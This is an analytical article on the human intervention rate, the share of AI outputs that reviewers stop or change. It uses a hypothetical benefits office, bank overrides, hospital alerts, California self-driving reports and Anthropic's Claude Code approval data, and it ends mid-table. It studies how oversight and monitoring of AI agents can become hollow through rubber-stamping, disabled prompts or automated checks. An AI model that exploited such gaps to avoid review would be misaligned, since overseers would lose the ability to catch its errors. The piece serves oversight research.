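# The human intervention rate as a measure of oversight of AI-assisted work

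## Human review of AI output and the counting of interventions

The human intervention rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that a human reviewer stops, changes or sends back before they take effect. Organisations that require a person to approve software's proposals can usually calculate the rate from their own records, and banks, hospitals and vehicle regulators have counted the same kind of event for years. The rate is hardest to interpret when it falls to zero, because this can happen either when the system makes no errors or when the reviewer checks nothing.

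An AI system takes in the material of a case, such as an application form, a scan or a piece of code, and produces a recommendation, a draft or a proposed action that it will carry out once someone agrees. A person then approves this output or does something else with it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from specialists performing tasks themselves to overseeing what an AI system produces. They name medicine, education and the courts as fields with practical, ethical and legal reasons to keep a person in that role. The person can catch inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, take over when the system fails, and answer for the decision.

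At an imaginary benefits office, people apply for help with rent or living costs and send in payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements. An AI system processes each file and recommends granting, reducing or refusing the benefit. The recommendation appears on a caseworker's screen, and no letter or payment goes out until the caseworker approves. In one month the system makes 10,000 recommendations and the staff approve them all unchanged, so the office's intervention rate for the month is zero.

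### What counts as an intervention

The caseworker's screen is a review gate, the point in a process where an AI output waits for a person's approval. An intervention is any act by which a reviewer stops, changes or sends back the output before it takes effect. A caseworker intervenes, for example, by returning a file because the system has misread a payslip, correcting a date in the decision letter, or putting a refusal on hold. An override is an intervention in which the reviewer replaces the AI's recommendation with a different decision, such as granting a benefit that the system recommended refusing.

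A correction counts as an intervention only if it is made before the output takes effect. If a caseworker approves a refusal in March and a tribunal reverses it in June, the reversal corrects an error but is not an intervention, because the refusal had already taken effect. The rate is the number of interventions divided by the number of outputs on which a reviewer could have intervened. It excludes outputs that never went through the review stage. Organisations differ in what they treat as one output.

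In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use "intervention" more broadly, to include flagging or escalating a case and retraining or redesigning the system. They also distinguish between layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs. In systemic oversight, other people examine the system's behaviour across many cases, often over days or weeks, and change the system or the work around it. Caseworkers carry out real-time oversight, and the intervention rate measures how often they intervene. The managers who read the rate carry out systemic oversight, usually without the case files in front of them.

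### Approving beforehand and watching

A person can supervise an AI system by giving approval at a gate, or by letting the system run, watching it, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Writers often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give automatic flight guidance, hospital infusion pumps and industrial robots in safety cages as examples of human on the loop. Designers set limits in advance, the machine works within them, and people monitor it continuously. Some machines, such as a car's fuel injection system, run too fast for anyone to supervise usefully from moment to moment.

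If a caseworker at a review gate does nothing, the case waits, whereas a running system's output all goes through unless someone steps in. A count of zero interventions therefore has different records behind it in each setting. The benefits office has 10,000 recorded approvals, each with a name and a time, although a click on "approve" is poor evidence that anybody opened the file. Someone who watched a running system for a month and never stepped in may leave no record, and the count alone would not show whether anyone was watching.

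People also move between the two arrangements, and the counts change when they do. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic for writing and running software with an AI agent (a system that can take actions as well as produce text). In its initial configuration, Claude Code asked users to approve each command and file change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that newer users switched off these individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the running agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

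As users gained experience, a manager who counted only refused approvals would find fewer interventions, while one who counted only interruptions would find more. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. That is plausible, but the figures cannot show whether a user who did not interrupt was watching.

### Where such counts come from

Lenders were counting how often staff overrode a model's decision long before present AI systems existed. A credit scoring model turns facts about an applicant into points, and the bank sets a cut-off score below which it will not normally lend. Bankers call it a low-side override when staff lend to someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override when they turn away someone above it.

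Supervisors worried that banks overrode their scoring models too often. In a bulletin on these models, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, told bank managers to review reports on how overrides performed (OCC, 1997). It listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had seen. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another federal bank supervisor, raised the same concern in the scoring chapter of its credit card manual, dated March 2007. The chapter directs examiners to review the number and types of overrides and determine their effect on loan quality (FDIC, 2024). The FDIC reasons that a bank with a high volume of overrides might as well have no cut-off score, but it allows for a temporary rise, for instance while a bank gains confidence in a new system.

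A bank with no overrides had little to fear from that passage. But elsewhere in the chapter, the FDIC warns that using an unvalidated model is riskier when a bank bases its lending decisions on the score alone. A bank whose staff never override the score is in effect doing this, so its safety depends on someone having tested the model.

In hospitals, the count runs in the opposite direction from the one in the benefits office. A doctor enters a prescription, the software warns of an allergy or a clash between drugs, and the doctor dismisses the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers had judged from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the kind of alert. A doctor may be right to dismiss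 a warning about a drug that the patient has already tolerated, but the same keystroke from a doctor who has stopped reading warnings may let a dangerous prescription through.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* says an override may reflect a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision, and advises managers against relying on a single override rate. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make dismissal a dangerous habit, so that clinicians overlook the warnings that matter. In a hospital the habitual click overrides the software, whereas in the benefits office it would accept the software's output.

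California tried a count of this sort on public roads. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies testing self-driving cars to keep data on disengagements, defined as switches out of autonomous mode after the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the measure in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its statement of reasons, the DMV complained that companies over-reported routine deactivations unrelated to safety. It also described the old duty as covering precautionary takeovers, a wider reading than the definition suggests. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the replacements, among them system failures,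 vehicles that come to a standstill and hard braking. These events reflect the car's own performance and do not depend on how cautious the test driver was.

The newest counts concern the actions of AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but concedes that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Both points are relevant to the benefits office.

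### Three accounts of one zero

The question is what the office's zero should lead anyone to believe about the system, the staff and the decisions. Three accounts fit it.

The system may make very few errors, leaving the caseworkers little or nothing to correct. Interventions can become less frequent while the work improves. By Anthropic's own measurements, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled.

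The caseworkers may instead be rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them. Even a reviewer who does examine them can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

The caseworkers may also have no real power to intervene. They may have too little time for each file or no access to the documents the system used, or a rule may allow only a supervisor to change a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar case, in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made and the organisation has never made room for that person's judgement.

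Faas and colleagues use a list from earlier work by Sterz and others of what an effective overseer needs: the means to act, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of their own faculties (which a tired overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. A caseworker without the means or the knowledge cannot intervene, and one who is exhausted or indifferent may approve decisions without checking them. In either case, the office could record zero interventions even if hundreds of decisions were wrong.

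Each explanation calls for a different response. If the system is reliable, the office can leave it unchanged and ask whether caseworkers should spend their time approving easy cases. If staff approve cases without checking them, the office has to change the review process, perhaps by asking for a reason with each decision or giving people fewer files in a row. If staff see errors but cannot act on them, reminders and training will not help, and the office has to give them the time, documents or authority to do so.

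An office that mistakes unchecked approval for a reliable system may remove the review altogether. If it instead blames a reliable system's low intervention rate on lazy caseworkers, it will add checks to correct decisions and make applicants wait longer for their money. The explanations can also be true at the same time, for example where the system handles renewals almost perfectly and caseworkers skim the refusals because the queue is long.

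### Why consequence matters

How much effort to put into finding out why an intervention rate is zero depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose the same office runs a spelling checker over its letters, and staff accept every suggestion for a month. The checker may be excellent, or staff may be accepting its suggestions without reading them. The office doesn't need to find out which, because a bad suggestion only puts a misspelt word into a letter, and investigating would be more trouble than the misspellings.

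Refusals of benefit are different because an applicant who is wrongly refused may miss the rent, and back payment six months later does not undo an eviction. The office may never hear of the error, since the applicant may not learn that the system misread a payslip and may not appeal. A process is a consequential workflow if its errors seriously harm someone or are hard to reverse, and in this one the review gate may be the last chance to stop a mistake. An intervention rate of zero there needs an explanation supported by evidence, even if the explanation is that the system works well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

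Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses of AI need no supervision, arguably including the text-adventure game AI Dungeon. They also say that checking afterwards can be enough where an organisation can undo errors cheaply, as a bank does when it reverses a fraudulent transaction in time. But they want anyone who forgoes supervision to explain why, because a developer can easily call a product harmless without thinking about it.

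In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the user's approval with an automated check as the default on several of its product's subscription plans, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run live services. In its earlier data, which its own model classified, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An intervention rate over all those actions would almost entirely reflect the reversible ones. The benefits office's 10,000 decisions are similarly mixed. They include renewals that nobody would dispute and refusals that leave a household without income, and the office has to explain why there were no interventions on the refusals in particular.

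## How the intervention rate is calculated

The benefits office's rate was easy to calculate because every recommendation went to a caseworker and no caseworker changed one. In most workplaces, some outputs never reach a person, and people respond to the rest in different ways. The rate then depends on which responses the organisation counts and what it divides that count by.

Suppose a company's accounts department uses a payments agent, an AI system that reads invoices and proposes payments to suppliers. In one month the agent proposes 2,000 payments. The department's software releases 800 of them automatically, because they are small sums for regular suppliers, and shows the other 1,200 to staff. Staff reject none. They edit 30, usually to correct an amount, and return 18 to ask for a missing document. Weeks later the company reverses six other payments. The department can calculate at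 least five rates from these records.

| Acts counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections (0) | Payments shown to staff (1,200) | 0% |
| Rejections and edits (30) | Payments shown to staff (1,200) | 2.5% |
| Rejections, edits and returns (48) | Payments shown to staff (1,200) | 4.0% |
| Rejections, edits and returns (48) | All proposed payments (2,000) | 2.4% |
| Rejections, edits, returns and later reversals (54) | All proposed payments (2,000) | 2.7% |

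The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the zero can be reached honestly. The rate is 4.0% when counted the same way as the benefits office's.

### Which acts count

Software usually records rejections clearly, as button presses, but counting only rejections leaves out corrections. An employee who sees a payment that is right except for the amount will normally correct the amount instead of rejecting the payment. In the example, staff acted on 48 payments, and a count of rejections would miss all of them.

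The department needs a separate rule for which edits count, because changing £9,100 to £1,900 and adding a comma to the payment reference are both edits. It could reasonably count only changes to the amount, the payee or the date, provided it decides this before it sees the figures.

When staff return a payment for documents, they have intervened because they delayed it, but they have not necessarily found an error. The agent may have read the invoice correctly, and the supplier may have forgotten to attach a delivery note. The payment goes back into the queue when the document arrives. If the software logs it as a new proposal, the department will count the same payment twice in the denominator.

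Later reversals belong in a separate figure. A wrong payment that staff approved is an escaped error, meaning a wrong output that passes the review gate. The 2.7% in the table adds reversals to interventions. This combined rate rises when staff miss more errors and the company reverses more payments, so less careful review would make the department look more vigilant.

People who watch a running agent intervene by interrupting it, and their reasons vary. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions of its programming agent, Claude Code. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which Anthropic counted as one category. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

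A programmer may interrupt the agent to add context, such as that the company is about to replace its database, even though the agent was working sensibly with what it knew. The interruption counts as an intervention if it stops an action, but anyone who reads it as the correction of an error will overestimate how often the agent is wrong.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The user's answer may change what Claude Code does next, but the user has not interrupted it. Counting these questions separately makes sense because an agent that asks more of them may give people less reason to interrupt.

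### What to divide by

Dividing by all 2,000 payments produces a lower rate because staff had no chance to intervene in 800 of them. That rate can also change when staff work the same way as before. Suppose the department raises the limit for automatic release, so that staff see only 500 payments and still intervene in 4% of them. They now intervene 20 times, or in 1.0% of all 2,000 payments. A manager who sees the rate fall from 2.4% to 1.0% might conclude that the agent has improved.

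Dividing by the payments shown to staff keeps the rate at 4.0%, which accurately describes their behaviour. But this rate doesn't show that the share of payments nobody checks has risen from 40% to 75%, so the department has to publish that share as well.

In Claude Code, users largely set the denominator. The 97% approval rate for single actions means that they reject 3% of these permission prompts. But Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that approves some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad. 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice.

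The 3% excludes actions that these settings approve and actions that the tool allows by design. Anthropic's earlier post on how it built the automated check includes reading files and searching a project in the second group. That post also reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, so the rejection rate was then about 7%. People tend to write approval rules for commands they would have approved anyway, which should leave a larger share of doubtful commands among the prompts and raise the rejection rate, but the rate fell. Users may have become less careful, or the agent's requests may have become safer. Neither post gives enough detail about its method to tell which.

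The rejection rate is undefined for a session with no prompts, because the user has nothing to reject and the calculation divides zero by zero. A spreadsheet set up to suppress error messages may well display the result as 0%. An office that switched off its review gate for a month could then end up with the same figure as one whose staff had examined 10,000 files and approved them all.

Sometimes an outsider cannot tell whether anyone could have intervened. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic used its model to classify the actions from the surrounding text, and a check found that the classifications sometimes included a person where there was none, so the true share may be lower. It could also be higher, because a customer may have staff who review the agent's work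 later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

### Actions, batches and sessions

The 4.0% is the share of individual payments in which someone intervened. If staff approve payments in 60 batches of 20, the department could instead report the share of batches in which someone intervened. That share would be 5% if all 48 interventions were in three batches, and 80% if each were in a different batch.

A low rate per action can be a high rate per session. If users rejected 3% of prompts at random, the chance of at least one rejection in a session with 50 prompts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Rejections probably cluster in certain sessions and among certain users, so the true share of sessions with a rejection is likely to be lower. Even so, a user who rejects 3% of prompts may reject something on most working days.

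The 3% rejection rate is also far below the 39% that Anthropic reports for whole plans. A user who rejects a plan may be preventing dozens of actions they would otherwise have had to refuse one at a time, or may simply prefer another approach. Pooling the two kinds of request would hide the higher rate for plans. With 97 prompts for every three plans, the combined rejection rate would be about 4%.

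Researchers who study running agents often use the turn, one stretch of the agent's work, as their unit. In Anthropic's data, the typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% had passed 45 minutes by early January 2026. A rate per turn counts each of these as one opportunity to interrupt, regardless of length. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* draws on usage logs from the same tool and separates turns by human input. To study supervision, it then merges the turns into sessions, which fit productivity data better. This is reasonable, but a rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per turn.

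### When oversight moves from one count to another

People can change how they supervise without supervising less. In Anthropic's figures, experienced Claude Code users switched off approval prompts more often than newer users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

These averages could include a user who at first receives 100 prompts and refuses three. Later she switches the prompts off, watches the agent work and interrupts it three times. Her refusals have fallen to zero and her interruptions have risen to three, but she has stepped in just as often as before. When she refused a command, she stopped it before it ran, but by the time she interrupts, several commands may already have taken effect.

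The averages may not describe people like her. Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so the people who switched off their prompts may not be the ones who interrupt more. It also offers other explanations. New users start with prompts on by default, and experienced users may take on harder work that needs more human input. Longer turns would also give them more time to find a reason to interrupt.

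Oversight can also move earlier, when a user corrects a plan and then has fewer actions to refuse, or it can move from people to software. When Anthropic's automated check replaces the prompts, it blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the tool goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At Gusto, one of the companies using it, about 10% of sessions included a block. A software block doesn't count as a human intervention, but it changes what is left for people to decide, because many of the remaining requests will be for actions the software has already blocked. A rejection rate for those requests would not be comparable with the old 3%.

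### Breaking the rate down

An overall rate averages over very different cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,200 payments shown to staff are first payments to a new bank account, where the risk of fraud is higher and the money is hard to recover. If staff made all 48 interventions on the other 1,100 payments, they intervened in 4.4% of those and in none of the payments to new accounts, a difference that can't be seen in the department's overall rate of 4.0%.

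The same applies to reviewers. If six employees handle 200 payments each and one of them makes all 48 interventions, her rate is 24% and everyone else's is zero. She may receive the most difficult invoices, or the others may not be reading theirs. A manager can't tell which from the breakdown, but knows whom to ask.

Breaking figures down by type of case can also reveal unexpected patterns in where people pay attention. In Anthropic's data on agents built by other companies, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Being involved in an action doesn't mean intervening in it, but people can intervene only where they are involved, so they could have intervened in a smaller share of actions on the complex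 tasks.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements every year, and the reports had most of these problems. The California Code of Regulations counted both failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, and whether a takeover is needed for safety is a matter of judgement. If a driver takes the wheel because a cyclist ahead is wobbling, nobody can be sure afterwards whether the car would have hit the cyclist. A company that taught its drivers to take over early would tend to report more disengagements than one that taught them to wait, even if the cars were equally good.

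Companies also had to state whether the driver, a passenger, a remote operator or the technology initiated each disengagement. The total therefore included both human and automatic disengagements. Similarly, a count of every time an agent stops would include both human interruptions and stops to ask a question.

The denominator was the number of miles driven in autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), published in February, presented the results for the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025. The department warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to operate beyond the testing stage. As a company moved its cars from testing into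 service, their miles and any takeovers would no longer be counted.

The rules of April 2026 abolished the disengagement report because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department adopted a narrower measure that commenters on the draft rules had asked for. A company testing cars with a driver aboard must report each time the driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must report the failure whatever a simulation predicts would have happened. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports, which cover cars in deployment.

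The narrower count no longer includes cases where a driver takes over just before the car makes a mistake but there is no identifiable malfunction. The rule leaves much less room for interpretation on hard braking. A company must report any braking by the automated system that cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

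Takeovers also cannot measure the safety of a car that has no driver. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Their count of driver takeovers would have been zero throughout.

The regulation does let the department distinguish a month of driving without system failures from a month without testing, when the rate would be zero divided by zero. A company with no failures in a month must report that there were none, and must separately report the miles its cars drove or state that it did no testing.

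### What to publish with a rate

Anyone who publishes an intervention rate should state the period, the unit and the acts that count, and give the number of interventions and the number of outputs on which someone could have intervened. Readers also need to know how many outputs bypassed review, how many the organisation reversed later, and what the rate was for the most consequential cases. If the settings or definitions changed during the period, the statement should include the date. For the accounts department, all this fits into a short paragraph:

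> In September the agent proposed 2,000 payments. Staff reviewed 1,200 and intervened in 48 of those (4.0%) before payment, editing 30, returning 18 for documents and rejecting none. The software released the other 800 without review, under a £500 limit that did not change during the month. Staff intervened in none of the 100 first payments to a new bank account that they reviewed. The company later reversed six payments, four of which staff had approved.

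A reader of this paragraph would probably ask what staff had checked on the 100 new accounts and how they had missed the four reversed payments. The reader would not know to ask either question after seeing only "4.0%".

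## What a near-zero rate can and cannot show

Reviewers intervene on wrong outputs and on correct ones, and the intervention rate adds the two together. How many wrong outputs they stop depends on how many there are, how many the reviewers recognise, and how often they act on what they recognise. As a formula, this is

r = q·d·a + (1 − q)·f

where r is the human intervention rate and the other letters have these meanings:

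- q is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong by a standard independent of the reviewer.
- d is the detection rate, the chance that a reviewer recognises a wrong output as wrong.
- a is the action rate, the chance that a reviewer who has recognised an error intervenes.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a reviewer intervenes on a correct output.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. Caseworkers recognise 70% of those errors (140) and act on 90% of the ones they recognise (126). They also stop 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations (98). That makes 224 interventions, so r is 2.24%. The catch rate, d times a, is 63%, and 74 errors go uncorrected. The formula ignores interventions that stop an error by luck, as when a caseworker returns a file for a missing document and the file also contains an error that nobody had noticed.

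Each of the three explanations for the benefits office's zero intervention rate corresponds to a small value of a different variable. If the system is reliable, q is small. If caseworkers rubber-stamp files, d is small, because they can't recognise errors in files they don't read. If they see errors but have no authority to change them, a is small. The match isn't perfect, because a lack of time or documents can also reduce d.

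One measured number cannot determine four unknowns. The accounts department's 4.0% would fit an agent that gets 5% of payments wrong with staff who catch 80% of the errors, an agent that gets 40% wrong with staff who catch 10%, or a perfect agent whose staff stop 4% of correct payments. A zero is a little more informative. Neither term in the formula can be negative, so both q·d·a and (1 − q)·f must be at or near zero, but q·d·a is small whenever any one of q, d or a is small.

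### The rule of three

The benefits office's caseworkers may intervene occasionally but, by chance, not have done so in one month's files. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect, and they have a simple way to work out how high the true rate could still be.

If caseworkers intervene on each case with probability r, independently of the other cases, the chance that they make no interventions in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for r. The result, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for r. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse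 events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 cases.

For the benefits office, 3/10,000 is 0.03%. If the true intervention rate were 0.03%, only about one month in 20 would have no interventions, and such months would be rarer at any higher rate.

This limit applies to the intervention rate, not the error rate. A manager who concludes that the system is wrong in fewer than 0.03% of cases has assumed that caseworkers catch every error and act on it. If they catch half, the limit on the error rate is 0.06%, and if they catch one in 100, it is 3%. Similarly, when a drug trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long.

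Software engineers face a similar problem when tests produce no failures. They use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether a test run has failed. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) treats doubt about the oracle as an important source of doubt about a safety claim that rests on testing. At a review gate, the caseworker is the oracle, and the office is partly trying to find out whether she can be trusted to notice failures.

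### What a known error rate adds

Suppose an independent auditor re-examines a sample of the files and finds that 2% of the recommendations were wrong. About 200 of the 10,000 recommendations were therefore wrong, and all of them passed because nobody intervened. The rule of three applies to these 200 chances to catch an error, so the catch rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. Dividing the 0.03% limit on r by the 2% error rate gives the same limit.

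The limit depends heavily on what the audit finds, as the exact formula shows for several error rates:

| Error rate | Errors that passed, of 10,000 cases | Upper limit on the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 2% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the error rate is 2%, the office can rule out the system's reliability as the full explanation for the near-zero intervention rate. It still doesn't know whether its caseworkers failed to see the errors or saw them and could not act, because the limit applies to the product of d and a. If the error rate is 0.03%, the office has evidence that the system is reliable but has learnt very little about its caseworkers, because they had only three errors to catch.

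The upper limit on the catch rate is uncertain because the audit only estimates the error rate. If the 2% comes from ten errors in a sample of 500 files, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. The upper limit would then be between about 0.8% and 3%, and even 3% is low enough to worry the office.

### Two offices with the same zero

Without an audit, an intervention rate of zero does little to distinguish a good office from a bad one. Two smaller benefits offices might each handle 500 cases and make no interventions. For simplicity, we can assume that caseworkers in both offices never stop a correct recommendation, so f is 0.

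| | Well-run office | Badly run office |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 2% |
| Expected interventions | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of no interventions | 74% | 82% |
| Expected escaped errors | 0.2 | 9.8 |

The chance of no interventions is (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰⁰, or about 74%, in the well-run office and (1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰⁰, or about 82%, in the badly run one. Both offices will most likely record zero interventions, even though the badly run one lets through 49 times as many errors.

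By Bayes' rule, an inspector who sees the zero should take the odds she gave beforehand that the office is well run and multiply them by 74/82, the ratio of the chances of a zero in a well-run office and in one that is not. If she started at 50%, she should now be at about 47%. If she started at 90%, she should now be at about 89%. The zero is therefore weak evidence, and it counts slightly against the office being well run.

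A longer run of zeros would point more strongly to the badly run office. Over 10,000 cases, the well-run office would average six interventions and the badly run office four, so zero interventions would be about seven times as likely in the badly run office. But that result would be improbable in both, at 0.25% and 1.8% respectively, and the inspector should consider explanations she had left out. The system might be better than she had imagined, or the caseworkers might not be reading the files at all.

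Since the zero adds so little evidence, her conclusion depends mostly on her prior, meaning what she believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new one has reacted. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But an analyst who starts from the old agent's record, and thinks the new one is unlikely to be much worse, gets an expected risk of 0.022%.

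Winkler and colleagues also show that using a supposedly neutral prior still requires a choice, because several such priors are in common use and they lead to very different answers when the count is zero. They recommend openly using all the available information, which for the inspector would include the error rates of similar systems and the record of similar staff. Others could then challenge her prior, but anyone who infers from a zero that an office is well run has also relied on a prior, probably without stating it.

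### The missing false alarms

The comparison assumed that caseworkers never stop a correct recommendation, which is a strong assumption about people who exercise judgement. When errors are rare, most interventions can be false alarms even if caseworkers seldom stop a correct recommendation. Suppose a system is wrong in 0.1% of 10,000 cases, and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors and stop 0.5% of the correct recommendations. They intervene about 56 times but stop only six errors.

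The same arithmetic applied to the newborn daughter of one of the people who wrote the contrast-agent example. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test never gave false positives, she certainly had the disorder. But *The First Positive* (2000) calculates that, at a false-positive rate of one in 13,000, her chance of having it was only 4.9%, because the disorder affects one baby in 250,000.

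A reliable system therefore explains why the benefits office's caseworkers caught no errors, but not why they never stopped a correct recommendation, by mistake or out of caution, in 10,000 files. By the rule of three, f must also be below about 0.03%. Rubber-stamping would explain both results, because caseworkers who don't read the files have no reason to stop any of them. A lack of authority would also explain both.

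Suppose that two experts who judged the same files independently would differ on 5% of them, perhaps over whether a loan from a brother counts as income. If the system and the caseworker were two such experts, they would disagree on about 500 of 10,000 files. The chance that they never disagreed would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻²²³. The 5% is an assumption, but the argument holds at much lower rates. If the experts differed on only one file in 2,000, they would still disagree on about five files, and the chance of no disagreement would be below 1%.

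People who judge for themselves do overrule correct outputs in experiments. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The system classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, but the participants' final answers for that block were right only 81.45% of the time. In at least 8.5% of cases, then, they must have overruled the system when it was right, even though the researchers had told them it had scored 96% in validation. The participants were doing an unfamiliar task in a laboratory, and disagreeing with the system had no consequences for them. An experienced caseworker with a queue to clear would probably overrule correct outputs less often,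 but to match the office's record she would have to do it hundreds of times less often than the participants did.

A small suspicion that nobody is judging the files can grow quickly as agreement accumulates. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) give the example of a police line-up. In their model, a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, a witness picks out the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all pick out the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Ten witnesses are unlikely to agree at a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests a biased one.

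An inspector at the benefits office might start by thinking there is a 1% chance that caseworkers approve everything regardless of what is in the file. If independent caseworkers would disagree with the system on 5% of files, she should raise that estimate to 50% after 90 approvals in a row and to 99.7% after 200. This calculation assumes that caseworkers either judge independently and act on their judgment or approve everything. Two replies to the argument describe conscientious caseworkers who do neither.

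### Stopping only clear errors

The office may have told its caseworkers to stop a recommendation only if it is clearly wrong. The caseworker would then approve the system's answer about the brother's loan because it was defensible, even though two experts could disagree about it. The instruction would have to keep more than 99% of expert disagreements from leading to interventions for a month with none to have even a 5% chance. That is possible if nearly all the disagreements are matters of taste, but the instruction would probably also keep caseworkers from stopping some real errors.

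Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to analyse this trade-off. The theory distinguishes between how well people can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) and how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive (response bias). A caseworker who stops few files may be bad at recognising errors, or she may be good at it but require strong evidence before she acts.

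In the usual version of the theory, every file gives the caseworker some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the recommendation is wrong, but some correct recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She intervenes when the impression exceeds a threshold. If she raises the threshold, she stops fewer correct recommendations but also fewer wrong ones.

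If the impressions in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. Psychologists write it d′ (unrelated to the detection rate d) and calculate it as z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. The formula gives the price of a very low false-alarm rate:

| Sensitivity (d′) | False-alarm rate if staff catch 60% of errors | Catch rate if the false-alarm rate is 0.03% |
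|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.8% |
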